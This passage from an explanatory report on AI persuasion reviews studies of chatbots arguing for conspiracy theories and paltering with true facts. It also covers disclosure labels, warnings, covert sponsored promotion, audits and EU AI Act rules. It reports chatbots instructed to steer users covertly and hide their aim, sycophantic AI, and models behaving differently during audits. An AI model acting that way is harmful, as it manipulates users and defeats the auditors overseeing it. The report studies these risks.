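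Telling GPT-4o to be accurate did, however, make it less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories. The results probably differ because conspiracy theories have less true material to support them than ordinary political positions do. Someone arguing for a higher pension age can find plenty of accurate figures, so lies add little, whereas someone arguing that the Moon landings were faked soon runs out of them. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o sound more hesitant, so we can't attribute the whole loss of persuasiveness to the missing falsehoods. Still, the two sets of experiments together suggest that lying helps most when a claim has the least true evidence behind it, and that persuaders have little need to lie in ordinary politics.

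### What accuracy can't fix

Even when arguing for conspiracy theories, the AI often didn't need to lie to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims for the theory were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the average conversation. In the third experiment, where the AI was told to be truthful, belief rose by 5.1 points in these conversations.

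The researchers call this "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. Daphne did it when she told Charles only true things about the closed shop. A chatbot could do it to support the theory about aircraft by saying that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and that the CIA once ran experiments on mind control. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker who assessed them one at a time would pass them. The chatbot would mislead by leaving out other facts, such as that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice.

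To catch this, someone has to compare the whole argument with what a fair account would include. That is feasible for arguments about the trails behind aircraft, since the science is settled. It is much harder for a dispute about pensions, where people disagree about what counts as a fair balance of arguments.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the relevant facts. Two people may agree about how the Parthenon Marbles came to London, how many visitors see them there and what Greek law says, but still disagree about whether Britain should return them. An AI could change either person's mind using only accurate claims, and no fact-check could establish whether the change was an improvement. For cases where nobody can verify the truth, Jones and Bergen propose testing whether AI can persuade people of both sides of the same question. If it can, its persuasive power doesn't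 depend on which side is right. That result is alarming for a conspiracy theory but harder to interpret for the Marbles, since AI might persuade people of both sides because both have good arguments.

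## Whether disclosure, rules and rival sources can limit the harm

No fact-check can settle whether the Marbles should go back to Greece, so it makes sense to look for remedies that don't require an answer. The easiest is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Union now requires this under Article 50 of its AI Act, which regulates AI according to how risky its uses are. Enforcement of the Act's transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

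### Labels that say "AI"

Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

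Earlier results on disclosure were mixed, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But some of those studies measured what people thought of a message, which is a poor guide to its influence. In one study, people who learned that advice came from AI thought the source was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people saw beforehand:

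| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. A label still matters where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a person, as the members of r/ChangeMyView did. It removes that deception even if the argument remains just as convincing.

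Participants learned from the instructions which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had orders to hide its aim. Some of the drop may be a reaction to the order to hide its aim, in which case a campaign that hid nothing would lose less influence by disclosing its instructions. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have left the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that a campaign could misstate its purpose unless someone checks.

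### Warnings about motive

A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence even when it reveals nothing about that particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings of a few sentences, which explained that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate and that it may emphasise one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing and on 15 other political questions, such warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference.

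The warning reduced persuasion modestly, by about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. However, the percentage reduction may be too low, because some of the measured change was probably not persuasion. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice, and no warning could prevent that. The chatbots mostly argued against people's existing views, so this drift would look like persuasion, and no group had a neutral conversation that could be used to measure it. Without the drift, the total change would be smaller, and the warning would have removed a larger share of it.

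AI also persuaded people less after a longer exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), in which they spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Their self-reported AI literacy improved too, but this didn't explain the drop in persuasion, so it is unclear which parts of the exercise a school would need to copy.

These results leave open whether people become more discerning or just more suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, provide some evidence that they just become more suspicious. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training material favoured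 the party they opposed. Some of these also read about Sam Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

The version with Altman reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants were still listening, since they wrote more and argued back more, but they were resisting a chatbot whose position agreed with expert opinion. This is one half of the dilemma Deller described, in which people protect themselves from bad arguments by rejecting good ones too.

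Both accounts of Altman were true, but each left out facts that would have weakened it. A rival politician or company can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence with an accurate but one-sided message, whether or not the chatbot is biased. In this way, rival sources limit harmless persuasion as well as harmful persuasion.

A third group read a neutral warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, but the warning had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was almost as general, but it mentioned motives as well as mistakes. Perhaps people discount a speaker with a motive more than one who might be mistaken. That would also explain why disclosing the chatbot's instructions worked and the AI label did not. However, the studies used different topics and models, so this is only a plausible reading.

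Warnings may also be less effective against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on an AI that told users what they wanted to hear. Explicit warnings made people trust it slightly less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. People have no reason to remember the warning when a chatbot agrees with them, as they would if it attacked their opinion.

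### Sponsored advice

Disclosure has worked least well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored", so people choosing without steering would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

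| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

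The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, it removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, from 41 points above the 20% baseline to about 35. Perhaps people resist less when little is at stake, because a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other. Hiding the promotion reduced the chatbot's influence far more than disclosing it did, but hidden promotion still doubled the baseline rate, and few people noticed it.

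### What an outside audit would find

If users can't spot steering, an outside auditor might. The auditor can put the same questions to a chatbot many times and compare the answers. Pradhan and colleagues did something like this when they presented six models with users who leaned in opposite directions. An auditor can find a stable slant this way on any subject they think to ask about, and could repeat the audit regularly to see whether an update had changed it.

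The hidden instruction used by Velez and colleagues shows what an audit could miss. Their chatbot raised universal basic income in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, but that alone would not have hidden it. An auditor who read 100 of those conversations would very probably have come across the subject:

1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The auditor would have struggled to recognise what it meant, because a sentence about basic income looks natural in a conversation about household bills. Because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, the auditor would also have found arguments on both sides and might have concluded that the chatbot was balanced. To discover the instruction, the auditor would have had to compare conversations with users who held opposite views on this one subject, out of all the subjects a company might care about.

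Salvi and colleagues could identify steering because they had chosen the sponsored books at random. But an outsider who finds that a chatbot often recommends one publisher can't tell whether the publisher paid for the recommendations or has good books. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. Models may also behave differently during an audit. They now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

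Auditors given the instructions and logs would find hidden orders and payments, but they could not learn from those records how many objections to nuclear power a fair answer should mention.

### What the law forbids

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

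1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

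Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system has learned manipulative techniques from its training data. This partly solves the problem of responsibility that companion apps raise. A company can still avoid a fine if the manipulation was incidental and it took suitable precautions.

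The fourth condition excludes a great deal of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial or economic harm, and that whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration and the victims' vulnerability. The chatbot that posed as a bereaved mother to recruit Ruth as an organ donor would probably be outside the ban, because registering as a donor is not a significant harm. The European Commission also considers a chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm if it uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. So the Act does not ban a process harm unless a significant outcome harm is likely to follow.

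Accurate but one-sided persuasion usually fails to meet two of the conditions. One is that the technique is deceptive, which the guidelines describe as presenting false or misleading information. A selection of true facts can mislead, but to prove that it does, a regulator would have to define a fair selection. The other is significant harm. Someone whose view of the pension age has moved 10 points has not lost money or fallen ill, and any harm is mostly to public debate, with each person bearing a tiny share. Political persuasion is not exempt, since the guidelines count radicalisation that may lead to violence as a possible harm, but most of it is far milder.

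The guidelines set a higher standard when they describe lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. A chatbot that hides its sponsor falls short of this standard, but hiding a sponsor isn't enough to violate the ban. EU consumer law may cover some of these cases when the chatbot is selling something, because it forbids misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

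Companies' own safety rules have a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and most such measures are voluntary. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and left it to other policies, including limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold that September for models whose manipulative ability could cause severe, large-scale harm. Thresholds like this are meant for the danger that Floridi and Linch describe, and an assistant that gives its users five arguments for a policy and one against would not reach them.

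### McKenna's Political Argument

One could respond by writing rules that do cover one-sidedness. McKenna's Political Argument is that such rules would become part of the quarrels they were supposed to settle. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose everyone agreed on conditions that make persuasive AI acceptable. Its claims must be true and its arguments valid, people must hear a balance of views, and whoever runs it must mean well.
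2. On most issues where people will want to use persuasive AI, they disagree about what is true.
3. They will therefore also disagree about whether a given chatbot meets the conditions.
4. So the conditions can't resolve the political conflict over the chatbot, and they give the two sides something new to fight about.
5. As such conflicts accumulate, people will grow more suspicious of the technology itself.

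In McKenna's example, a new vaccine against a potentially serious illness has passed all the required checks. Ideally, more than 95% of people would have it, to protect the whole population. Health officials use AI to write messages about its benefits, and perhaps build a chatbot for people who hesitate to have it or give it to their children. Whether someone approves of this will depend on what they think of the vaccine. A person who doubts that its benefits outweigh its risks will be very suspicious of the chatbot and may campaign against it.

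Each condition then turns into an argument about the vaccine. Officials say the chatbot's claims are true because the trials support them, and a sceptic answers that the trials were too short. Officials give a rare side effect one sentence because it is rare, while the sceptic thinks it should take up half the conversation. A sceptic who thinks the officials are protecting a drug company will even dispute their good intentions.

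Something similar is already happening to political neutrality, as both sides in US politics want unbiased AI but disagree about which AI is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe how Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats worry that AI reproduces racial and other biases in human writing.

A rule requiring truth or balance could do some good even though, as the argument says, it won't end such disputes. Courts and medicines regulators judge disputed claims all the time, and the vaccine itself had to pass such a judgement. A rule against false medical claims would stop the chatbot from saying that the vaccine has no side effects, even if sceptics distrusted whoever enforced it. The argument is much stronger when the judge has a stake in the answer. A government that promotes a vaccine and also decides whether criticism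 of it is balanced gives its opponents good reason to object. The argument is stronger still for questions like the pension age, where no body of experts could settle what the balance should be.

### Rules that don't require a judgement of truth

Some rules avoid most of this difficulty, because people who disagree about the vaccine can still agree on whether someone has followed them. A rule could require the health chatbot to show who runs it and what its instructions are, and a doctor and a sceptic could both check whether it did. Velez and colleagues expect openly persuasive conversations to be easier to regulate than stealthy ones, and the conversations that changed minds in their experiment were openly persuasive.

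Such a rule takes no side on the facts, but it still affects outcomes. Suppose 92% of children in a city have had the vaccine, and the chatbot would raise that to 96%. If disclosure halves the gain, as it roughly halved the change of opinion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, coverage stops at 94%, just short of the target. Nobody has tested disclosure with a chatbot like this one, but officials could reasonably object that it might lead to more deaths. That objection is about whether the rule's benefits justify its harms, however, and the vaccine's opponents could debate that without first agreeing that the vaccine works.

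Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI promised to do with its system prompts, also wouldn't reveal a slant from training. Officials may insist that their chatbot only informs people and so has nothing to disclose. Requiring every company to publish its chatbots' instructions would at least avoid having to decide which chatbots count as persuaders.

It is also possible to check who paid for a chatbot's advice. EU rules already require political advertisements to name their sponsors and to explain how any personal data was used to select their audience. The rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest them as a model. Since labels had so little effect in the book experiment, legislators might prefer to forbid companies from selling their assistants' recommendations, which they could do without judging which books are good. A ban on paid recommendations would not stop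 a company from using its assistant to promote its own interests, such as lighter regulation of AI.

Rules on market concentration fit McKenna's main worry best, because they limit how much of the supply of arguments one company controls, whatever those arguments say. The 101 councillors show how much rival sources might help. With one shared adviser, their majority was right 70% of the time. If they divide about equally among three equally good advisers who make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least two advisers are:

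0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

With five advisers the figure is about 84%. A few competing assistants are clearly better than one, but they fall well short of the near-certainty the councillors had when each consulted someone different. The gain also depends on the assistants making their mistakes independently, and companies that train their models on much the same text may produce assistants that are wrong about the same things. Competition may even make flattery worse if people choose the assistant that agrees with them.

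A government could also misuse these rules for political ends, investigating a company for its market share when it really objects to what the company's assistant says about the government. But a court can check a market share, so the company would have a better chance of defending itself than against a charge that its assistant's answers lacked balance.
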